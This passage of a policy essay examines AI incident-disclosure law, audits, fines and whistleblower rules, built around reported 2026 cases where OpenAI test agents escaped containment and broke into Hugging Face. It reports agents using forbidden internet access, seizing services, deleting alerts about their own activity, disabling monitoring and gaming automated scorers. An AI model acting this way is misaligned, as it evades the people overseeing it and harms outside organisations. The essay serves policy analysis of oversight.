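OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for about eight weeks before the company published anything. The table, based mostly on OpenAI's technical report, compares the company's responses.

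| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | Who outside knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent communicating in an unapproved way and cases of forbidden internet access | Apparently nobody | Nothing that the report mentions |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | Apparently nobody | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
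| 5–7 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | The software's supplier, whom OpenAI told about the flaw | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing two days later |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking OpenAI's models to the break-in | Hugging Face, which had already announced the break-in | Stopped the test, blocked anyone from running it again and restricted network access |
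| 21–29 July | More detail from its investigation | The public | Shut down the family of models involved and locked away their weights |
| August | Also, preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability | The public | Disclosed the training pause, the hold on its largest run and the new monitoring rules |

OpenAI stopped the test and restricted network access before it published its own account of the incident, so that account didn't cause those steps. The main change between 5 July and 20 July was that OpenAI learned its models had harmed another company.

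OpenAI also learned that Hugging Face knew about the break-in. Hugging Face had told the public and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI's managers must have expected the story to come out. They learned of the harm and the likely exposure at almost the same time, so a timeline can't separate the effects of the two.

Hugging Face's announcement probably sped up the diagnosis, though it didn't start the response. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring, and staff didn't connect it to Hugging Face until the two companies compared evidence the next day. By then OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet, so its decision to publish is weak evidence of what it would do after an incident that nobody else had noticed. Anthropic's decision is better evidence of how it would act in that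 situation, because its victims didn't know about the break-ins.

The August changes came after publication, but OpenAI attributed them both to the incident and to Astra, a model it said was not involved in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework, and it added further monitoring for that model. Some of the slowdown would therefore probably have happened even without the incident or its publicity.

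OpenAI had also shown that it could act firmly on a problem before the public knew about it. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, KQED reports.

Pressure from officials seems a weaker explanation for the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August. OpenAI had already announced the pause by then. Much of the official pressure was also a reaction to the disclosures. Two days after Meta confirmed its incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question the company's safeguards. Disclosure is supposed to work partly by prompting letters like this, so they don't really compete with it as an explanation.

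Disclosure therefore clearly led to Anthropic's search and to some of the safeguards that followed. At OpenAI, the harm to Hugging Face probably prompted most of the emergency response, while public demands may have led the company to publish more than it otherwise would have. No one knows how much the publicity contributed to the training pause.

The warnings in May and June suggest another way a reporting duty could have helped. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the agents' improvised communication or didn't grasp its significance, although an internal team had seen signs of it in May. If the law had required somebody to report that a model had got around its restrictions, those leaders might have heard about it weeks before the break-in.

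### Why California's law didn't require a report

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face break-in caused none of these.

That left the category for models that deceive their own developer, which excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED treats OpenAI's test as excluded. This is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and didn't intend the models to escape. But even if the exclusion doesn't apply, it isn't clear that the models deceived OpenAI. Greenblatt wrote that they often tried to trick the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. So OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to file a report with the state.

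Excluding tests from reporting requirements generally makes sense. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to learn what their models can do, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials and might discourage testing. But the exclusion works only if what a model does in a test has no effect outside it.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but their bill would probably not have required a report on that break-in. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of certain events, such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss-of-control scenario, and only when they happen outside "structured testing". The draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

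A better trigger would be a model gaining access to a system that its developer neither owned nor had permission to enter. It would apply whether or not anyone was harmed, and whether or not the model was being tested. It would have covered the break-ins at all four companies, including the ones that Google considered too minor to mention. It would have missed some of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, because some of the trouble was inside the company's own network. Covering that would require a second trigger, for any model that gets past a barrier meant to contain it, and would produce many more reports.

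Any targeted disclosure rule has this difficulty, because legislators have to choose which facts companies must disclose before they know which ones will matter. Mine inspectors can draw on a long history of accidents to decide what counts as an imminent danger. California legislators had almost no AI accidents to learn from when they wrote SB 53, so they described the disasters they feared and left out the kind of near miss that happened first. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. OpenAI has itself called for California to strengthen it, and the governor's November recommendations include broader incident reporting. Letting an agency update the list of reportable events would also help, since the next surprising incident may not fit the new definition either.

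But a wider definition alone would not have led Anthropic to search its records, because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what had happened there. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might still not know about its own models' break-ins, unless officials had promptly warned other developers what to look for.

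## When disclosure overwhelms its readers

A wider duty to report incidents would give officials and the public more to read, but the best-known critics of disclosure laws think people already receive far more than they can use. The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) surveyed disclosure rules in many areas, including loans, medical treatment and contracts, and argued that they regularly fail because people don't read, understand or remember what they receive. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they concluded that disclosure "does not work" and "cannot be fixed".

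Disclosure can overwhelm readers in two ways, through overload and accumulation. Overload happens when a single document contains more than its reader can absorb. American police, for example, must tell suspects about their rights before questioning them. These warnings average 96 words and can run to 408, but a psychologist who studied them estimated that people can take in fewer than 75. Accumulation happens when many documents compete for the same person's time, even if each is clear. After the financial crisis, the US consumer finance regulator designed a simpler mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but home buyers get it in a stack of at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed 100 pages.

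Good editing can reduce the overload within one form but not the accumulation of forms, because the agency that improves one form has no power over the other 49. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture. Each legislature adds a disclosure that seems like a small burden, without counting the attention it takes away from other disclosures. The rules also tend to grow, since after every scandal people find another fact that somebody should have disclosed. The proposals to widen California's incident reporting after the 2026 break-ins fit this pattern, although that doesn't make them wrong.

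### What extra information does to readers

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) describes a field experiment on the effects of complexity. Bhargava and Manoli mailed different notices about the Earned Income Tax Credit, which gives money to low-paid American workers, and counted how many people claimed it. With the baseline notice, 14% did. A simpler notice raised this to about 20%, and a more complex one lowered it to about 10%. Adding information about what other people did also reduced claims.

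Extra information can help if it saves readers some work. In another experiment, older Americans choosing a Medicare drug plan got a letter comparing what the plans would cost them personally. Among recipients, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of those who didn't get the letter, and recipients' predicted costs fell by an average of about $100 a year. Shortening a document doesn't always help. In a laboratory experiment, replacing mutual funds' long prospectuses with summaries barely changed which investments people chose, perhaps because they still didn't know how to use the facts.

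All of these readers were ordinary consumers. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with AI safety documents, whose main readers are specialists.

### Experts who read for everyone else

Most people don't need to read a system card if somebody competent reads it for them. In an influential 1979 argument in law and economics, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde held that a few careful buyers can protect all the others, because a seller that can't tell which buyers are careful has to offer everyone good terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that companies often can identify careful readers and give the better terms only to them. They add that consumer watchdogs mostly rely on their own tests and could do their work without a disclosure law.

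These objections are weaker for frontier AI. A developer can't protect only careful readers from a pandemic, so any reduction in catastrophic risk those readers achieve benefits other people too. Watchdogs can test a public model themselves, but they can't test one used only by the company's staff, and they may never hear about a break-in that the company keeps quiet. As *Disclosure as Distribution* points out, Ben-Shahar and Schneider also concede that sophisticated readers sometimes help naive ones.

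Companies may respond even when hardly anyone reads what they publish. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Most studies found that calorie labels had little or no effect on diners, but fast-food chains in places that required the labels added more healthy main dishes than chains elsewhere. Average calories per main dish changed similarly in both groups, presumably because the most fattening dishes became more fattening.

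Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies overestimate how closely the public is watching, and ask whether the effect will last once companies realise this. Very long documents could also weaken the effect, because managers have less reason to worry about what is on page 150 if they think nobody will read that far.

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with about 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against disclosure but objects that they never say what would count as success. He distinguishes "static" disclosures, which help people choose among existing products, from "dynamic" ones, which push sellers to improve their products. Let *s* be a product's actual safety and *r* the safety buyers think it has. A static disclosure succeeds if it brings *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure succeeds if *r* moves when *s* does, ideally by the same amount (∂*r*/∂*s*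 = 1), so that the seller gets full credit for an improvement.

A disclosure can help readers understand a general risk but make them worse at comparing products. Craswell imagines a warning on every food package that high sodium is dangerous. Shoppers might learn to worry about salt but become less likely to notice which brand has less of it. Similarly, suppose every developer states in its system cards that the risk of catastrophe is low. Readers might be right to believe this, but a developer that halved the remaining risk would get no credit.

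Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns patients and borrowers who made poor choices, so it is about static disclosure. That makes it less relevant to AI safety disclosure, whose purpose is mostly dynamic. But overload and accumulation are still problems, because readers can't respond to a change they never notice. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb suggests testing which disclosures work instead of presuming against all of them, and this seems right for AI too.

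### The length and number of system cards

The table shows roughly how many pages some of the main system cards have had at two developers.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4: 60 | Claude 2: under 20 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o: about 30 | Claude 3: about 40 |
| 2025 | GPT-5: about 60 | Claude 4: about 120 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: just over 30 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 210; Claude Fable 5: 319 |

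Anthropic's system cards are more than 15 times as long as they were in 2023, while OpenAI's haven't grown. Overload from long cards is therefore mainly a problem with Anthropic's, but both companies keep adding to the number of cards to read. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, lists eight OpenAI models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, or about one every eight weeks. Anthropic published at least eight system cards between February and September 2026. If they averaged 200 pages and a careful reader took three minutes a page, reading eight would take 80 hours, or two working weeks.

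Releases also tend to coincide. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released models in the same week that September.

No developer appears to publish figures on how many people read its system cards, so the best evidence comes from people who write about them. Zvi Mowshowitz covers nearly every major release on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. His February review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, took three posts to cover one model, only two months after Anthropic's previous Opus model. By June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he was passing quickly over whatever had changed little since three other recent cards. In September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* said that cards now came so often that the review would focus on changes.

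This is a sensible way to save time, but an unfixed problem may drop out of the coverage if it stays the same from one card to the next.

But a card that is too long for a journalist with an hour to spare can still be too short for an expert. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's much shorter card for that model "stingy", and he wasn't confident that its tests would have revealed a new dangerous ability.

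### Bad news on page 29 and on page 4

Where a developer puts an admission can matter more than the document's length. OpenAI announced its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in the introduction to the system card but, as Gallagher points out, acknowledged only on page 29 that they might not appear to meet its own framework's standard. That passage led to the dispute over safeguards against misalignment. The card was only a little over 30 pages long, so its length can't explain why the reassuring information came first. Someone who read only the introduction would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

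Anthropic did better in a much longer document, the card of more than 200 pages for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On page 4, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, and that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic likewise admitted that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of security tests. Readers still have to trust that Anthropic chose the right bad news for the summary.

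The Midas Project found OpenAI's admission anyway and made the company answer for it. That supports the argument that a few experts can read for everyone. But they don't all look for the same things. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a weekend spent reading the 244 pages of both companies' cards from that week. The models' strange behavior stuck with its author. In a hacking exercise, for instance, GPT-5.3-Codex found a leaked password and used it to delete the alerts about its own activity. Such stories are easier to retell than a doubt about the wording of a safety framework, so they will probably reach more people.

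### Can AI tools do the reading?

AI models can read 319 pages in minutes, and Don't Worry About the Vase already advises readers who get confused by a system card to ask a model about it. It suggests Fable, among other models, so some readers may be asking a developer's own product to explain that developer's safety record.

Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for information about companies for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The agents noticeably improved the search, but the researchers still manually checked every item the agents found. This kind of check catches false findings but not facts the agents missed, which are the bigger worry with an admission like the one on page 29.

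AI models have improved a great deal since then, but there is still little evidence on how reliably they read safety documents. Zhu's study of framework revisions is discouraging, since the Claude models that rechecked a sample often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change. Researchers could fairly easily run a better test by giving AI tools old system cards in which experts had found important admissions, then counting how many of those admissions the tools flagged and how many harmless passages they flagged. Both numbers matter, especially when serious problems are rare.

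### Sorting incident reports

Suppose a state office receives 1,000 incident reports in a year and 10 of them are serious. The office uses software that flags 90% of serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The software flags 9 serious reports and about 50 others (5% of 990), so roughly one flagged report in seven is serious.

Now suppose the state widens its definition of an incident. It receives 10,000 reports, of which 20 are serious. The same software flags 18 serious reports and about 500 others (5% of 9,980), and only about one flag in 29 is worth following up. The software hasn't become worse, but the serious reports have become rarer. If *p* is the share of all reports that are serious, *t* the share of serious reports that the software catches and *f* the share of other reports that it wrongly flags, then

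share of flagged reports that are serious = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, *p* falls from 1% to 0.2%.

If each flagged report takes two hours to check, the wider definition raises the office's work from about 120 hours to about 1,030, or half a year for one person. It also doubles the number of serious incidents the office finds, from 9 to 18, which works out to about 100 more hours for each extra incident. That would be worthwhile if one of them were a model breaking into another company's systems. So the false alarms are mostly a reason to hire enough staff rather than to keep the definition narrow. If a state widens the definition without hiring anyone, its staff may start to ignore the flags.

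Better software would help too. The office would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% to get back to one useful flag in about seven, but stricter software usually misses more serious reports. The office could also run a second, equally good program on whatever the first one flagged. If the two programs made mistakes independently, about 16 serious reports and 25 others would be left. But two AI models may well misread the same report in the same way, and then the second program would add little.

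The real number of reports is confidential and probably much smaller, because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Much more sorting happens inside the companies. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it looked for further break-ins in August 2026. Software with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have wrongly flagged about 24 million of them, and even a rate of one in a million would have wrongly flagged about 480. Officials see only what is left after this sorting, so they have an interest in how it works as well as in the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, lists the handling of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

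### Remedies and what they lose

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short standard summary | Overload | Caveats, and anything the form doesn't ask about |
| Layers of detail | Overload | Some readers at each layer |
| Materiality threshold | Overload and accumulation | Small events that form a pattern |
| Machine-readable fields | Both, for people with suitable software | Context, such as how a developer ran a test |
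| Different reports for different readers | Both | The chance for one group to check what another was told |

A short standard summary would have every developer answer the same questions in the same order. Order can matter a lot. Loewenstein and colleagues describe how *US News & World Report* used to list the universities it ranked 26th to 50th alphabetically, with each one's rank beside its name. Changes in rank had no effect on these universities until the magazine started listing them by rank. But a standard form can only cover dangers its designers thought of, and a form from 2025 might not have included a question about whether a model had broken into another company during a test. The form would need at least one open question, such as which result worried the developer most.

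Ben-Shahar and Schneider's more basic objection is that nobody can explain complicated things both briefly and simply. Technical terms are compact, so a writer who avoids them needs more words. Layers of detail partly solve this by giving hurried readers a summary and experts the full account. *Trust but Verify* works this way, with chapter introductions that a reader can understand without reading the rest. The risk is that a developer puts the good news in the summary and the doubts further down. A rule that any doubt about a claim must appear beside it would have moved OpenAI's admission from page 29 to the introduction.

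Under a materiality threshold, a developer has to report only what is important enough to affect a decision. If the threshold is vague, companies that fear penalties will report nearly everything. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of a doctor who must tell patients about any significant side effects of aspirin. They list more than 20, from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reactions. A company that doesn't fear penalties may report too little, much as Google decided that its model's break-ins weren't worth disclosing. A specific trigger, such as unauthorized access to a system, leaves companies less room to do either.

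Even a good threshold would miss some warnings. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026 might each have seemed too small to report, although together they pointed to the break-in that followed. A developer could report small events as a monthly count, with a sentence on each type. Officials could then see whether these events were becoming more common without reading thousands of reports.

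Machine-readable data would let outsiders compare many system cards without reading them all, and Illinois will require developers to publish their summaries in this form. Loewenstein and colleagues note that such data can also have unplanned uses, as happened with GPS. But two numbers in the same column may not be comparable. Campsie and colleagues warn that developers often report the same benchmark using different versions, tools or settings. Each result therefore needs fields for the test version and the safeguards that were on, which would make the data more complicated.

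The American laws already require different reports for different readers, with incident reports going to officials and system cards to everyone. This spares the public a lot of noise and protects sensitive details, but it also prevents journalists and rival developers from noticing something that officials missed. Preparing several versions also costs money. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that such fixed costs weigh most heavily on small companies, though this is a minor concern here because the heaviest duties fall only on large developers. A more serious risk is that the versions disagree. Officials could check for this by comparing each public summary with the confidential report behind it, but only if they have the staff and the legal power.

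## Checks and penalties that give disclosure force

A state official who compares a developer's public summary with the confidential report behind it might find a false statement. Whether the developer cares depends on what the official can do next. A developer that only has to answer questions faces what Fox called soft accountability. Accountability is stronger if an outsider can check the developer's answers, an authority can punish false ones, and employees can contradict them without losing their jobs.

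### Who checks, and who pays them

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits. From January 2028, each large developer must have one every year, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and must give the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general if they ask.

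California has twice dropped plans to require outside reviews of AI developers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, as Lawfare recounts. SB 53 still required outside assessments in July 2025, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts advising Newsom now want independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. The two auditing laws that California enacted in September set standards for auditors and create a registry of them, but don't require any developer to hire one.

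Evaluators mostly work under contract to the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote the registry law, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Wijk and colleagues admitted to a similar worry about their work at OpenAI. The Illinois ban on financial interests probably won't remove this worry, since it presumably allows the audit fee. There are also very few clients, so an auditor that worked for five large developers could lose a fifth of its business by angering one.

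Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to let in several outside groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they write.

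The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains how to organise this kind of checking under SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. They propose that developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. They concede that California isn't fully equipped to do this verification. It still has to build up its evaluators and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

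Few people can do this work, and they change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives developers' incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### What an audit can prove

Even a completely independent auditor needs criteria to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the trade publication CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. In Illinois, the standard may be a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. The National Law Review describes the audits as checks on compliance with that framework, though Mondaq describes them more broadly, as examining a model's risks and mitigations.

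Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that helps with more than 5 of the 100 requests in a biological weapons test. A second promises "appropriate safeguards" wherever it judges the risk unacceptable. Both release models that help with 7. An auditor reruns the test and reports that the first developer broke its promise. The auditor then finds minutes showing that the second developer's managers judged the risk acceptable, and reports full compliance. A customer comparing the two summaries would pick the second developer, although the models are equally dangerous.

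An audit against a framework with few specific commitments proves little, and it can reward the developer for keeping the framework that way. For example, xAI's switch from a numerical limit to "acceptable" risk would make an auditor's job much easier and the result much less informative.

This objection is weaker for statements of fact. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff follow the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but an auditor with access to the alert records could find out in an afternoon. An auditor could also look for incidents the developer should have reported but didn't, and neither check requires an ambitious framework.

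Making audits compulsory also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan has the opposite worry, that companies will test for show unless the law is strict. Both concerns seem right, which is a reason for the state to set some of the standards, as Newsom's experts recommend, so that even a minimal assessment is useful.

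### How much a fine is worth

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million for catastrophic incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

A company must have revenue of more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer. At that threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes.

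Delaying a release costs far more. In the earlier example, making a model safer cost $45 million, mostly because of a two-week delay. Even if a fine were certain (*p* = 1), *p* × *L* would be far below *C*:

1 × $1 million < $45 million.

A developer would have to pay 45 maximum fines to match the cost of the delay. If each violation had only a one-in-five chance of leading to a fine, that would take 225 violations. Illinois allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first, according to the National Law Review, so 16 maximum fines would be enough there (one of $1 million and 15 of $3 million, or $46 million in total).

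A fine could still matter because of the publicity it brings. The fines behind the OSHA press releases started at about $40,000, and the publicity changed workplaces that hadn't paid anything. Suppose an official finding that a developer had lied about its safety tests raised its chance of losing $200 million in contracts by 20 percentage points. That would add $40 million to the expected loss, which is 40 times the fine itself and nearly as much as the delay would cost.

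But an authority has to discover a violation before it can fine anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without third-party verification, the law might be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, including over OpenAI's disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general did act after the Hugging Face break-in, a highly conspicuous incident.

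### The enforcement record to December 2026

| Action | What officials wanted | Did it rely on something a company had published? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general, 3 August | Preserved records, no retaliation against whistleblowers, a halt to certain hacking tests | Yes: OpenAI's account of the incident and Hugging Face's technical timeline, along with press reports |
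| California's investigation and subpoena of OpenAI, September | Answers about cybersecurity incidents and risks | Probably: it began with the incident OpenAI had disclosed |
| Federal Trade Commission's demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and others, made public in October | Documents and testimony | Unclear, though several of the companies had announced incidents themselves |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | Court-ordered safeguards, profits, penalties | Yes: OpenAI's safety assurances, incident reports and research findings |

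The letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues shows most directly how officials can use a disclosure. They quoted OpenAI's post to define which records the company had to keep. OpenAI had disclosed that its models used exposed credentials on other public services, so the attorneys general asked for everything relating to such cases. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record".

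California went further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, calls this the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. In October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*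 (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. If so, the company takes the investigation much more seriously than it would a $1 million fine.

Bonta sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are general laws, and neither claim is for penalties under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that the models had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court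 has ruled on the allegations.

The penalties in this case could be even smaller than under SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 in total. A court might instead count the people misled, for instance, and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order to change how it tests models could cost more than any fine.

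The lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over evidence, according to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). A settlement before trial would probably limit how much the public learns.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. That suggests the public had heard about roughly a third of them. The gap may exaggerate how much OpenAI hid, though, since the company had announced on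 30 September that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations.

California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information and "self-serving blog posts", in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. If the state is right, a company can offer its published reports in place of answers to harder questions.

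### What employees can report

An employee may know that a published statement is false long before an auditor or attorney general does. SB 53 gives employees some protection if they report the falsehood. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets the law as letting any employee tell the attorney general that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk, broken its own framework or failed to report an incident. Under this interpretation, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it.

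Reporting a danger is harder when no law has been broken. For such reports, the law protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. It is unclear whether "covered employees" includes everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team.

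SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger before harm has happened, although the San Francisco Public Press suggests that they have no protection until afterward. As the Public Press notes, federal law goes further in aviation, rail and car making, where it protects employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. SB 53 doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a balance between public safety and companies' trade secrets. The Illinois law does cover contractors, according to Mondaq.

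Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. The channel might do more good than the protection for people who go to officials, because it gets warnings to people who can act on them. At OpenAI, such a channel might have brought the May warnings to the company's leaders before the July break-in.

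A company that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten or eleven minutes. The employee can also sue for damages, which could cost the company more, but according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, such cases will probably be long and expensive because so much of the law is ambiguous. SB 53 protects salary and benefits but doesn't address the threat that a company will take back an employee's shares, which may be worth more than the salary.

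SB 53 probably doesn't protect employees who share information with outside evaluators, because it covers only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a recent case in which OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Outsiders can't judge who was right without knowing what the employees shared. The firings may make other staff more careful about what they tell auditors.

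How clearly a developer writes its framework also affects what its staff can safely report. If the framework sets a limit of 5 in 100, an engineer who sees a result of 7 before a release has good reason to believe the company is about to break its promise. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the engineer has only an opinion about what is appropriate and would take a much bigger risk by going to the attorney general.

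### When published data become evidence

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives company lawyers an obvious reason to advise publishing less. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In October, it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In November, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California then cited both findings against the company.

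A company's published statements are easy for a plaintiff to use because the plaintiff doesn't have to obtain them from the company. In its June lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General's office based its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge, and most of its other allegations only on information and belief.

However, vague statements also carry legal risk. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public rests partly on general assurances about strict controls, which a cautious lawyer might leave in. The state also complains that OpenAI was not transparent enough. A developer that had published all 80 incidents would have given the state more to quote, but would have been harder to accuse of hiding them.

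A developer has more financial reason to disclose a safety failure when someone else is likely to expose it. Suppose disclosure adds $10 million to the developer's expected legal costs, while hiding the failure adds $40 million if it is exposed later. Hiding is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If only an auditor might expose the failure, with a 20% chance of finding it, the company stays quiet. The same is true if only an employee might, with a 20% chance of reporting it. If both might, independently of each other, the chance of exposure rises to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and disclosure becomes the cheaper choice.

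There is no good evidence yet that lawsuits have made AI safety reports vaguer. OpenAI published its October and November findings after California had opened its investigation, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit didn't stop it from publishing. Its next few system cards will be a better test, because its lawyers have now seen how the state used those findings. Legal protection for good-faith reports, which Kolt and colleagues favour, would reduce the risk of vaguer reporting. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could publish a failure just to avoid liability for it.

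### Flexible disclosure or fixed standards

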